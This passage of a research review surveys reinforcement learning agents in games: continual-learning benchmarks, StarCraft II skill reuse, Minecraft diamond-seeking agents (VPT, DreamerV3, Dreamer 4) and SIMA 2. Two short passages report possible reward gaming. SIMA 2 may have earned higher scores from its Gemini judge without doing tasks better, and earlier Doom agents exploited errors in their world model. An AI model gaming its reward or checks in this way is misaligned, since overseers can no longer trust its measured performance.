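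One type of sequence keeps the shooting task but changes the textures, monsters, obstacles or eye height. The other moves between scenarios, so the objective changes too. *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-Stationary Environments* introduced an earlier Doom benchmark, CRLMaze, which changed the light, textures and objects but kept the same object-collecting task.

The agents train for 200,000 steps on each task. Among the methods in the comparison is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights. In simplified form, it minimises

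loss on the new task + λ · Σᵢ Fᵢ·(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 from its old value adds 2.5 to the penalty if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.025 if Fᵢ is 0.1. A simpler method, L2, treats all weights as equally important.

PackNet instead divides the network between tasks. After each task, it freezes the most useful weights and frees the rest for later tasks. Progressive networks also freeze old weights, but they add new ones for every task. PackNet stays the same size, so it will eventually run out of free weights.

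The table shows results for the eight different scenarios, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Remedy | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClonEx-SAC | Replay and copying old behaviour | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| PackNet | Separate weights for each task | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| L2 | Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.71 | −0.04 | −0.32 |
| EWC | Larger penalty on important weights | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.38 |
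| Fine-tuning | None | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| A-GEM | Altering updates that conflict with stored examples | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.23 |

Tomilin and colleagues define average performance as the mean score over all of training, but these figures are probably closer to final scores. With eight tasks, an agent that scores zero on each task until it starts training on it could average at most 0.56, and four of these methods exceed that.

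Agents trained with ClonEx-SAC and PackNet forgot almost nothing and still learned new tasks quickly. The two penalty methods also preserved old skills, but they restricted changes to the network so much that it learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh network would. Weaker penalties increased forgetting without noticeably improving new learning.

Agents trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot a great deal, but their forward transfer of 0.23 was almost as high as that of the two best methods. When only the game's appearance changed, their forward transfer was 0.28, compared with 0.19 for PackNet and 0.13 for ClonEx-SAC. An agent therefore didn't need to remember old tasks to benefit from having trained on them. Tomilin and colleagues attribute most of the transfer to navigation, which the agent keeps practising because nearly every scenario requires it, even while it forgets how to do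 particular tasks. They saw no notable backward transfer.

Longer sequences helped somewhat. Across six methods, training on four other tasks first raised the average score on the last four tasks by 13% when only appearances changed and by 4% when objectives changed. Most of the 13% gain came from one method whose results varied widely between runs, and PackNet's score did not change. A harder test of whether skills accumulate would end with a task that needs several earlier skills at once, as the three-room Minecraft task did.

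The agents also had two aids that might not be available elsewhere, a label identifying the current task and a separate output layer for each task. When the researchers replaced the separate layers with a single shared one but kept the label, L2's score fell from 0.73 to 0.28 and PackNet's from 0.84 to 0.68. Every run used the same task order, so another order might rank the methods differently.

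Preventing forgetting can also take a lot of computer memory. On a four-task sequence, an agent that stored all its experience used over 500 gigabytes, compared with about 35 for most methods. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (2025) evaluates such resource use alongside forgetting and transfer. Its agents learn to navigate game mazes from about ten hours of recorded human play.

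Tomilin and colleagues also made a harder version of each of the eight scenarios, for instance with fewer platforms above the lava. PackNet did best on the sequence of harder versions, with an average of only 0.20. Its forgetting was just 0.04, but it had not learned much in the first place.

### Choosing which skill to reuse in StarCraft II

An agent with several stored skills has to decide which one suits a new task. In *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks*, Raghavan, Hostetler and colleagues (2020) pair each skill with a network that learns what the game looks like when the skill applies. They call each pair an eigentask. The agent uses these networks to select a skill, based on how closely the current situation resembles what each network has learned. The networks also generate artificial examples of old tasks for replay, so the agent doesn't have to store real ones.

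Learning alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, the agent learns the current task and sometimes follows a stored skill to explore. In the "sleep" phase, it merges what it has learned into its collection of skills, using generated examples of old tasks to prevent forgetting. During the wake phase, a mixing schedule sets the share of actions that stored skills choose, and lowers it over time. If that share is 60% and the combat skill gets 90% of it, the combat skill chooses 54% of actions, other stored skills choose 6%, and the policy being trained chooses the remaining 40%.

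The researchers tested the wake phase on StarCraft II mini-games:

- **A related skill helped.** Agents with a skill for fighting roaches learned to fight zerglings and banelings faster and finished with higher scores than agents trained on that task alone. They scored about 1.5 times the best published result for the same type of network, with a tenth of the training iterations.
- **Unrelated skills gave only an early lead.** With skills for moving and collecting minerals, agents started better at the same combat task but took longer to reach the level of an agent trained from scratch.
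- **An unsuitable skill did harm.** The system wrongly grouped the simple task of moving to a beacon with combat, and the combat skill slowed learning. A schedule that gave more weight to the new policy solved the problem.
- **A mixed task showed no clear effect.** Neither set of skills clearly helped or hindered agents that had to find enemies and then defeat them.

The record in the first result was low, and the 2018 relational agent, which trained for much longer, had scored far higher on that mini-game. The early leads also partly reflect how the scores were measured, because stored skills chose some of the actions in the scored games.

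Raghavan and colleagues trained the skills separately and grouped them by hand, as Tessler's team had done in Minecraft. They acknowledge that they had not yet run the full cycle of learning a skill, storing it and using it for the next task. Their results show that a suitable old skill can speed up exploration, and that choosing badly hinders the agent.

### Combining several remedies

Two years later, a larger team that included all five eigentask researchers ran the full cycle. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Sur, Faber and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework that can combine separately developed components. The team tested it on three StarCraft II mini-games with two variants each. The combat games had enemies in one group or two, and the mineral game had fog of war on or off.

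The basic system replays generated examples of the network's internal features instead of whole observations. The researchers then added one component at a time. One compresses stored observations to a 24th of their size. Another starts the sleep phase when the observations change markedly, instead of at fixed intervals. A third learns visual features from screen images without using reward.

The table gives results for a sequence in which each of the six variants appeared once, for 2 million steps. The final score is relative to that of specialists trained on a single task. Retention is negative when the agent forgets, and a transfer ratio above 1 means earlier tasks helped with later ones.

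| Agent | Final score | Retention | Forward transfer ratio | Hours per phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.64 | −3.4 | 1.19 | 3.5 |
| Replay | 0.80 | −3.1 | 1.42 | 9.0 |
| Replay and compression | 0.56 | −0.2 | 1.17 | 11.6 |
| Replay and adaptive sleep | 0.72 | −2.2 | 1.26 | 7.9 |
| Replay and learned visual features | 0.76 | −5.9 | 1.32 | 16.7 |

Replay improved both the final score and forward transfer, which is some of the better evidence that agents in these games can accumulate skills. But each task closely resembled another in the sequence, so transfer was easier than in COOM's varied scenarios. Compression almost eliminated forgetting, yet it produced the lowest final score because the agent learned less in the first place. The retention figures varied greatly between runs, so smaller differences may be due to chance.

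The benefit of replay also depended on the sequence of tasks. When two tasks alternated three times, the agent without replay finished with 0.90 and the one with replay with 0.82, probably because each task returned often enough for the agent without replay to relearn it.

Sur and colleagues report that their system needs about 2 million steps per task, compared with 10 million for specialists. This comparison overstates the system's efficiency, because its agents usually finished below the specialists' level. The experiments added only one component to the basic system at a time, so they don't show how well several would work together.

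### Testing old skills on new levels

An agent may remember a task and still be able to do it only on the levels where it practised. *CORA* (Powers, Xing and colleagues, 2021) checks for this by pausing training at regular intervals and testing agents on unseen versions of every task in the sequence. In one sequence of six two-dimensional Procgen games, agents train on 200 levels of each game and are tested on the generator's full range of levels. Another sequence has 15 tasks from the dungeon game NetHack, each with an easier version for training and usually a harder one for testing.

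CORA also measures forward transfer without any training on the new task. For a single pair of tasks, its measure is

10 · (score before training on the new task − score of an untrained agent) / highest score on that task

In the invented example, the agent scored 0.2 at crossing pits before practising and eventually reached 0.9, so its zero-shot transfer is 10 · 0.2 / 0.9 = 2.2. It then learned the task slightly more slowly than a new network would, which shows that a useful starting skill doesn't guarantee faster learning.

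Powers and colleagues compared CLEAR with the same type of agent without protection against forgetting. On the Procgen games, CLEAR reduced forgetting from 2.2 to 0.7, but zero-shot transfer was about the same (0.7 against 0.8). On the NetHack tasks, it reduced forgetting from 2.8 to 0.9, but transfer also fell, from 4.3 to 3.1. As in COOM, agents that forgot less were no better prepared for new tasks.

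The tests on unseen levels revealed further weaknesses. CLEAR overfitted to its training levels in two of the Procgen games and failed to learn a third, which the other methods did learn. In NetHack it scored much lower on the test versions of all 15 tasks, partly because those versions are harder. It also struggled to learn the later tasks. This problem had not appeared in the DeepMind Lab experiment, but that experiment used only four tasks.

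### Why solving each problem separately may not be enough

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, argue that researchers should aim to combine ten desirable properties in one agent. These include retaining skills while learning new ones, working within fixed limits on memory and computation, remembering events over long periods, and combining old skills in new plans. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has all ten.

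One of their reasons is that a remedy often creates another problem. Replaying everything requires more and more storage, and a separate network for every task requires more and more weights. Freezing weights protects a skill but prevents the agent from correcting it later. Meinert and colleagues consider CLEAR's results unusually direct evidence that an agent can keep old skills while learning new ones, but the experiments did not test what happens when old behaviour becomes wrong. In that case, CLEAR's penalty for changing behaviour could hinder the agent, a risk that Rolnick's team also acknowledged.

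Their other main reason is that most experiments divide learning into separate tasks, often tell the agent which one it is playing, and restart the game after each episode. An agent that wastes a scarce resource gets it back at the next restart. Meinert and colleagues propose testing agents in one continuous world without resets or task labels. Success in separate experiments would not show that an agent could handle these conditions together.

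They call their list of ten properties opinionated and accept that an agent might learn continually without all of them. The StarCraft II results support the narrower point that remedies can interfere with one another, since adding compression to replay reduced forgetting but lowered the final score. Ranking the agents only by forgetting would have put the one with both remedies first.

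## Minecraft: long tasks in newly generated worlds

Minecraft can generate a new landscape for every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. The rules, items and crafting recipes stay the same, and an agent can learn them over millions of steps. Earlier Minecraft experiments used hand-built mazes and rooms, but researchers have most often tested agents in generated worlds by asking them to find a diamond. OpenAI's VPT and Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 have all done so, with success rates from 0.4% to almost 20%. The agents can't be ranked by these rates because they had different controls, time limits and human help.

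### The steps to a diamond

Diamonds lie deep underground, and only an iron pickaxe can collect them. A player who starts with nothing has to work through 12 kinds of item:

1. Hit a tree to get logs, and turn them into planks and sticks.
2. Make a crafting table from planks, then use it to make a wooden pickaxe.
3. Dig up cobblestone with the wooden pickaxe and make a stone pickaxe.
4. Dig up iron ore with the stone pickaxe, build a furnace from cobblestone and smelt the ore into iron ingots.
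5. Make an iron pickaxe, dig down and find a diamond.

Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 a second. They can lose their progress at any point by dying or dropping a tool.

An agent that acts at random will not complete even the first step. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, note that a player already facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 steps in a row to get one log. If the agent presses the button at half of all steps, its chance of doing this in any given attempt is

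(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁹

At 20 steps a second, it would take 3.7 billion years on average to get its first log. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues make a similar calculation in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) for an agent that picks one of 25 actions at random at each step. They assume that a block takes 400 steps to break, which gives a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁵⁹ of breaking one. With Baker's figure of 60 steps, the chance would be about 10⁻⁸⁴, which is also negligible.

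Skilled agents also often fail because the chain is long. An agent that completes each of the 12 stages 90% of the time reaches the end in 28% of episodes, and one that completes each stage 60% of the time reaches it in 0.2%.

### The MineRL contests

The organisers of the MineRL contests of 2019, 2020 and 2021 asked entrants to build a program that could learn to obtain a diamond with little practice. The most successful reinforcement learning systems needed so much experience that few researchers could afford to train them, so the organisers set a strict limit on how many steps each program could play during training. Guss and colleagues wanted entrants to make up for the limited practice with human examples. The controls were simpler than a person's, with single commands for crafting.

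No team obtained a diamond in the 2019 MineRL competition, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but many got part of the way. The 2020 competition set the same task again (*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, 2021). *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports on the third contest, after which the organisers moved on to a wider range of tasks. By 2022, other researchers' agents had found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes, always with simplified controls.

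The 2019 contest deliberately limited how much agents could practise, so the failures there are not evidence that reinforcement learning could not solve the task. The later systems used far more play, far more human data or both.

### VPT: copying players from online videos

People have posted a vast number of Minecraft videos online, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues inferred the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines this as a model that predicts which action led from one observation to the next.

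Inferring an action from the frames before and after it is easier than predicting what a player will do next. If the inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player must have pressed the inventory key. A policy receives only the earlier frame and has to infer the player's intention.

Training had three stages:

1. **Label the videos.** Paid players recorded 1,962 hours of play, including their key presses and mouse movements. An inverse dynamics model trained on these recordings identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy in recordings it had not seen. Baker and colleagues collected about 270,000 hours of video, kept some 70,000 hours that showed ordinary play without logos or other overlays, and used the model to label them.
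2. **Clone the behaviour.** A policy learned to predict the labelled action from the current and earlier frames.
3. **Practise.** The policy continued with reinforcement learning in the game and received a reward for each new item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

In the second stage, training minimises

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

where aₜ is the labelled action and o₁ to oₜ are the frames up to that moment. If the policy gives the labelled action a probability of 0.8, that step adds 0.22 to the total. If it gives it only 0.1, the step adds 2.30.

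The cloned policy could chop trees, swim and hunt, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Further cloning on videos of players starting a new world improved its early play. Baker and colleagues then tested how much each stage contributed to reinforcement learning:

| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|
| Random network | Never reliably collected logs |
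| Policy cloned from all the videos | Made furnaces but could not smelt iron |
| The same, with extra cloning on early play | Made diamond pickaxes |
| The same, without a penalty for leaving the cloned policy | Got no further than crafting tables |

The penalty works like the one that kept AlphaStar close to human play. Without it, the agent showed catastrophic forgetting within a single task. While still learning to collect wood, it lost skills such as making a pickaxe because it had not yet received any reward for them.

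In ten-minute episodes, the finished agent made an iron pickaxe more than 80% of the time, found a diamond almost 20% of the time and made a diamond pickaxe 2.5% of the time. People with the same goal and time limit did so 57%, 15% and 12% of the time, respectively. The agent matched people at finding diamonds but was much worse at making the diamond pickaxe, which requires three diamonds. It had practised this one goal for about 194,000 hours, or 22 years.

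### DreamerV3: practising in imagination

DreamerV3 uses no human recordings. It learns a world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent did, but it keeps updating the model while it plays, so the model also learns from the new situations that the agent reaches as it improves. The process repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays the game and stores what it sees, does and receives.
2. The world model learns to compress each observation into a short code and to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue.
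3. Starting from stored situations, the policy and the world model together generate imagined sequences of about 16 steps, or less than a second of play.
4. The policy learns from these sequences, and the updated policy returns to the game.

A critic has to estimate everything that happens after an imagined sequence ends. The return for each step combines this estimate with the imagined rewards:

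Rₜ = rₜ + γ·cₜ·[(1 − λ)·vₜ + λ·Rₜ₊₁]

Here vₜ is the critic's estimate, cₜ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends, γ is 0.997 and λ is 0.95. If a step earns a reward of 1, the critic's estimate is 4 and the return calculated for the next step is 5, then Rₜ is 1 + 0.997 × (0.2 + 4.75) = 5.94.

Because future rewards are discounted, the reward for a diamond many steps away counts for almost nothing, but DreamerV3 also receives a reward of 1 the first time it obtains each of the 12 items. It has to discover how to obtain each item, and that some steps need several units of the same material.

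*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, reports that agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. A run of that length has room for at least 2,800 episodes, so it could meet this standard even if the agent failed in almost every episode. By the end of training, the agents found a diamond in 0.4% of episodes.

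DreamerV3 still did much better than other algorithms under the same conditions. Its average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow (a form of Q-learning) and 5.1 for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. None of these three found a diamond. The researchers had adjusted IMPALA and Rainbow for Minecraft, while DreamerV3 used the same settings as in more than 150 other tasks. This shows that the learning method works in many settings, but each task had a separately trained agent.

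### Dreamer 4: learning without playing

Dreamer 4 learns from 2,541 hours of recordings made for VPT and never plays Minecraft during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) chose this restriction in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* because trial and error can be slow or dangerous outside games, for example with robots.

Its world model, with 2 billion parameters, generates each new frame by removing noise. In training, the program mixes the compressed version of a real frame, z₁, with random noise, z₀:

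z = (1 − τ)·z₀ + τ·z₁

The network has to recover z₁ from this mixture, together with the earlier frames and the player's actions. If one number in the real frame is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25, the network receives −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1 and should output 0.8. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in four passes. This is fast enough for a person to play inside the model on one graphics processor. A player completed 14 of 16 tasks in the model, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. But the model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves.

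The researchers then trained the same network to copy the recorded players on 20 subtasks, such as mining iron ore, and to predict when a subtask had succeeded. In the last stage, the policy practised inside the world model. An imagined action became more likely if its return was at least as high as the critic had predicted, and less likely otherwise. The size of the difference between the return and the prediction did not matter, so subtasks with large returns could not dominate training. A penalty again kept the policy close to the copied behaviour.

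During tests, the agent followed a hand-written list of 25 entries, each giving a subtask and how many times to do it. The list began with 10 logs and 20 planks and ended with mining diamonds. It included a new crafting table for each pickaxe, so the agent never had to find its way back to an old one.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 hour-long episodes in which each agent obtained an item. All the agents learned only from recordings.

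| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch, no subtasks | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from scratch, with subtasks | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from a vision-language model, with subtasks | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model, no subtasks | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Cloning from the world model, with subtasks | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4 (the same, with imagined practice) | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

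Imagined practice raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%, so the world model was accurate enough to improve the policy beyond what it had learned from the recordings alone. Subtasks made an even larger difference, since without them the agent cloned from the world model made an iron pickaxe in only one episode in a thousand. Dreamer 4 is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn the individual skills from recordings, but much weaker evidence that it can plan the whole sequence. Its 0.7% success rate for diamonds is based on just seven diamonds, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.4%.

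### Why the success rates are not comparable

| | VPT with reinforcement learning | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 1,962 hours of labelled play and 70,000 hours of video | None | 2,541 hours of labelled play |
| Practice in the game | 194,000 hours | 1,400 hours | None |
| Reported hardware | 720 graphics processors for 9 days, for cloning only | 1 graphics processor for 9 days | 256 to 1,024 of Google's specialised processors |
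| Observations | 128 × 128 image | 64 × 64 image, plus inventory and health as numbers | 640 × 360 image |
| Crafting | Mouse and menus | One command per item | Mouse and menus |
| Breaking blocks | Normal speed | A few steps per block | Normal speed |
| Guidance towards the diamond | Rewards for items in training | Rewards for items in training | List of subtasks during the test |
| Episode length | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
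| Episodes with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4's 0.7% is not clearly an improvement on DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had harder controls and no practice in the game, but also twice as long per episode and a list of what to do. Its successful episodes took 20.7 minutes on average to reach a diamond, so it would probably have found few or none within VPT's ten-minute limit. VPT was far more successful in a sixth of the time, but it had practised in the game, which Dreamer 4's developers deliberately ruled out.

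The *Nature* paper contrasts DreamerV3's single graphics processor with the 720 that OpenAI used for VPT. DreamerV3 needed much less hardware, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more efficient its algorithm is. DreamerV3 could make a pickaxe with one command and break a block in a few steps, while VPT had to move items around a menu and hold the attack button for seconds at a time. The 720 processors were also used to clone a network with 500 million parameters. The agent that found diamonds started from a network with 248 million, and its reinforcement learning required further computing power.

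Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT's cloned policy with 100 times less data. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video that OpenAI collected. Compared with the 70,000 hours left after filtering, Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less. The VPT policy in this comparison also received no subtasks. It had been trained further to imitate early play, and it never made a wooden pickaxe. Another of Baker and colleagues' cloned policies, trained further on recordings of people building houses, made both wooden and stone tools. The fairest evidence for Dreamer 4 comes from comparing it with agents given the same recordings and subtasks.

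DreamerV3's results are not directly comparable with those of the MineRL contests either, although it used a version of the same platform. Its developers sped up block breaking, doubled the episode length and fixed several bugs. In the original version, an episode ended as soon as the agent broke a block of diamond ore, often before it could pick up the diamond and receive the reward.

### What a new landscape tests

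Agents in these Minecraft experiments start each episode in a newly generated world, so their ordinary success rate already measures how well they cope with unfamiliar maps. In Doom and Quake III, researchers have to withhold maps from training to measure this. VPT's agent found diamonds in almost a fifth of its episodes, which it could not have done by memorising their locations. It learned methods that work in many places, including digging in efficient patterns and exploring caves.

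But every world comes from the same generator and follows the same rules. Trees always provide wood, diamonds always lie deep underground and a pickaxe always has the same recipe. If an update doubled the iron needed for a pickaxe and moved diamonds to mountain tops, an agent trained on the old game might still gather three ingots and dig down. Success in thousands of new worlds under the old rules would not reveal this weakness. None of the three projects tested its agent with changed rules or recipes.

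Dreamer 4's developers tested whether its world model could handle unfamiliar surroundings. Besides the ordinary Overworld, Minecraft has two other dimensions, the Nether and the End, with different blocks, colours and terrain. The researchers trained a model on videos of all three but supplied the players' actions only for the Overworld, then measured how well it predicted the effects of actions in the other two. On a scale where 0% is a model trained without any actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, it scored 76% or 80%, depending on the measure of image quality.

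What the model learned about the effects of actions therefore carried over to places that look very different. It still needed videos of those places, because a model trained only on the Overworld predicted the Nether poorly. The test measured the quality of predicted images, not whether an agent could play there.

### New tasks in Minecraft, 2026

More recent work tests whether practice on some Minecraft tasks helps with others. *GROW* trains a vision-language model, which processes images and text, to play from the screen image. After initial training, the agent practised one set of tasks with reinforcement learning. The researchers then tested it on those tasks and on others it had not practised in this stage.

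| Type of task | Practised tasks, before and after | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in the landscape | 35.0% → 90.0% | 41.9% → 59.2% |
| Using menus | 10.0% → 92.5% | 21.3% → 68.2% |
| Combat | 45.0% → 85.0% | 19.8% → 47.5% |

Success rates rose for all three types of unpractised task, so the agent had not simply memorised solutions to the practised ones. The gains were about one to two thirds as large as those on practised tasks. Performance improved most on menu tasks, perhaps because making different items requires many of the same cursor movements. The agent could already do some of the unpractised tasks before this stage, so the results show only that reinforcement learning strengthened existing skills across tasks. The unpractised tasks also had the same game rules as the practised ones.

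Jeff Clune, who worked on VPT, told Scientific American (2025) that killing the Ender Dragon, the game's most fearsome creature, would be a bigger goal for a Minecraft agent than obtaining a diamond. Other researchers train one policy on many games. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) notes that such policies often control their characters less precisely and are less reliable in long tasks, which helps explain why some groups still focus on Minecraft alone.

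## Tests in games the agent was never trained on

Researchers built most of the agents described so far to play a single game. Since 2024, several groups have trained agents to play using the same screen and controls as a person, then tested them in games left out of training. Without further practice, these agents can often navigate, collect items, fight and use menus in a new game, but they struggle when its rules or display differ from those of the training games. Most learned largely by copying human players, so their results are better evidence about learning from recordings than about reinforcement learning.

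### One agent for many games

A Doom agent can't give orders in StarCraft II because the two games use different kinds of action. An agent that plays many games needs the same kind of observation and action in all of them, so researchers usually give it the screen image and let it press keys and move a mouse.

This interface also works with commercial games, which rarely give programs access to their internal data. For the same reason, a training program can't easily read a reward from these games, so most groups record people playing and train the agent by behaviour cloning.

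Many agents also start from a vision-language model, which has been trained on a large collection of images and text. It can read a menu or recognise a campfire before it has played any game. It accepts written instructions, so researchers can give it a new goal without retraining it.

Google DeepMind (2024) presented its agent SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) as a shift away from mastering individual games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (SIMA Team, 2024) describes how SIMA learned to follow instructions in research environments and commercial games. The agent received the screen image and a short instruction, such as "go to the campfire", and produced key presses and mouse movements. It learned by behaviour cloning alone, and its tasks typically took about ten seconds.

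The team trained agents on all the games but one, then tested them on the game left out and compared them with specialists trained only on that game. On average, the agents new to the game did nearly as well as the specialists, and in some games, including Goat Simulator 3, they did better. One likely reason is that trees, doors and vehicles look different in every game, so an agent that has seen many versions is better at recognising another.

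For short instructions, training on other games could therefore largely replace training on the game itself. But the specialists were a weak baseline because each had learned from only one game's recordings, so an agent could match them without playing well.

### SIMA 2 in familiar and unfamiliar games

SIMA could not reply or reason in words, and it understood only the vocabulary of its training instructions. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a successor built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's vision-language model. SIMA 2 writes text, which a program converts into key presses, mouse movements, replies to the user or notes for the agent itself.

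The network first learned from recordings, mostly of people playing in ten environments, seven of them commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Valheim. In some sessions one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so each instruction came before the actions it described. The team also trained the network on a small set of examples to which a larger Gemini model had added reasoning and dialogue. Ordinary Gemini training data helped the network keep its existing abilities.

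SIMA 2 was then trained with reinforcement learning, using only the training environments. Each task combined a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checked for success. SIMA 2 earned a reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about what it saw, and some tasks added shaping rewards for following instructions closely.

The team also ran its first tests in those environments, starting from saved states that were not in the training data. This is a mild test, because the maps, menus and items may all be familiar. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA and almost as often as experienced players. However, the time limits held the players back, since some tasks allowed only three seconds.

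The harder tests used two games that were not part of SIMA 2's game training. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village. The other was Minecraft, where the team used 50 tasks from the MineDojo collection, each in 15 different worlds. SIMA 2 received no further training for either game, so these are zero-shot results.

| | ASKA | MineDojo |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA | Only the most basic tasks, such as opening the map | Succeeded at least once on 2 of 50 tasks |
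| SIMA 2 | Over 10 percentage points above SIMA | Over 10 percentage points above SIMA; succeeded at least once on 26 of 50 tasks |
| People new to the game | 32% on 25 of the tasks | 19% on 16 of the tasks |

The figure of 26 out of 50 counts the tasks that SIMA 2 completed in at least one of 15 worlds, so it is not a success rate. An agent that completed each of those 26 tasks in only one world would have a success rate of 26/750, or 3.5%. SIMA 2 did better than that, but it still failed often.

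The human scores are low partly because they cover only first attempts under time limits. The SIMA Team chose first attempts because people learned a game's controls and layout within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 may come close to a beginner's first try, but the beginner improves within minutes. The team also warns against comparing the scores directly, because people mostly ran out of time, while the agents failed because they explored badly.

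Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to play these games. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. Training on games improved the model's play but weakened some of its other abilities. Compared with the original Flash-Lite, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. The team considers these losses modest, and they are far smaller than the near-total loss of conversational ability that other researchers have seen after training only on actions.

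### Generated worlds and practice without human examples

ASKA and Minecraft resemble SIMA 2's training games in that the player gathers resources and builds things, so the team also tried The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player clears black slime with a suction device. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes. It worked out from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen that it had to keep a mouse button pressed. A person chose each instruction along the way, so the test shows that SIMA 2 could carry out new actions but not that it could plan its own way through the game.

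Genie 3, a world model from Google DeepMind, generates realistic 3D scenes from a description and responds to keyboard and mouse input. SIMA 2 could walk to named objects in city streets and natural landscapes that Genie 3 had just created, despite having trained only in games and research environments. The team presents these first trials as examples and gives no success rate.

SIMA 2 can also keep learning in a new game without human recordings from it. The process has three steps:

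1. One Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that SIMA 2 could probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100.
3. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At first, SIMA 2 passed less than a quarter of the tasks, with a pass being a score of 50 or more. By the end it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for several hours. However, the final scores came from the same kind of Gemini judge that had guided its training, so some of the gain could reflect behaviour that earns higher scores without completing the task any better.

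In a second, more independent test, after practising tasks that Gemini had chosen, SIMA 2 followed a person's instructions through ASKA's early stages and built a shelter within an hour. The version without this practice made much less progress. These results are not zero-shot, because the agent had trained in ASKA, but that training used no human examples from the game.

The same method worked in worlds generated by Genie. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more, and also improved on most tasks in natural scenes, where it had not practised. Both sets of scenes came from Genie, so this doesn't show that the skills would carry over to an ordinary game. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agents had learned to exploit errors in their world model, which became clear only when they were tested in the real game.

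### Measuring what reinforcement learning adds

SIMA 2 differs from SIMA in its base model, its recordings and its use of reinforcement learning, so comparing the two can't show how much each change contributed. Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) better isolated the effect of reinforcement learning in *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*. They tested the same Minecraft agent in other 3D worlds before and after that stage of training.

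The agent gets its goal as a picture taken from another viewpoint, with the target object marked. It has to work out where that object is relative to itself, go there and interact with it, for example by breaking or attacking it. If the target is out of sight, the agent can use a hill or building that appears in both views to find its way.

A program created about 100,000 such tasks in Minecraft. It placed objects at a random spot, photographed them from some distance, marked one of them and moved the agent elsewhere. To mark an object, the program calculates where it appears in the picture. Its horizontal position in pixels is

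u = (W/2) · [1 + x / (z · tan(f/2))]

where W is the picture's width, x is how far the object lies to the right of the camera's line of sight, z is how far ahead it is, and f is the camera's horizontal angle of view. In a picture 640 pixels wide, with an angle of about 102 degrees, an object three blocks to the right and ten ahead appears about 400 pixels from the left edge. Another network then outlines the object around that point. The game's internal data show when the agent has succeeded, so nobody has to label tasks or judge results.

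The agent first learned by behaviour cloning and then by reinforcement learning on these tasks. Reinforcement learning raised its average success rate from 7% to 28%, and its success rate in archery from under 1% to 28%. Agents that skipped behaviour cloning failed, and the performance of those trained without a penalty for moving away from the cloned policy eventually collapsed, much as VPT's agent lost its skills without such a penalty.

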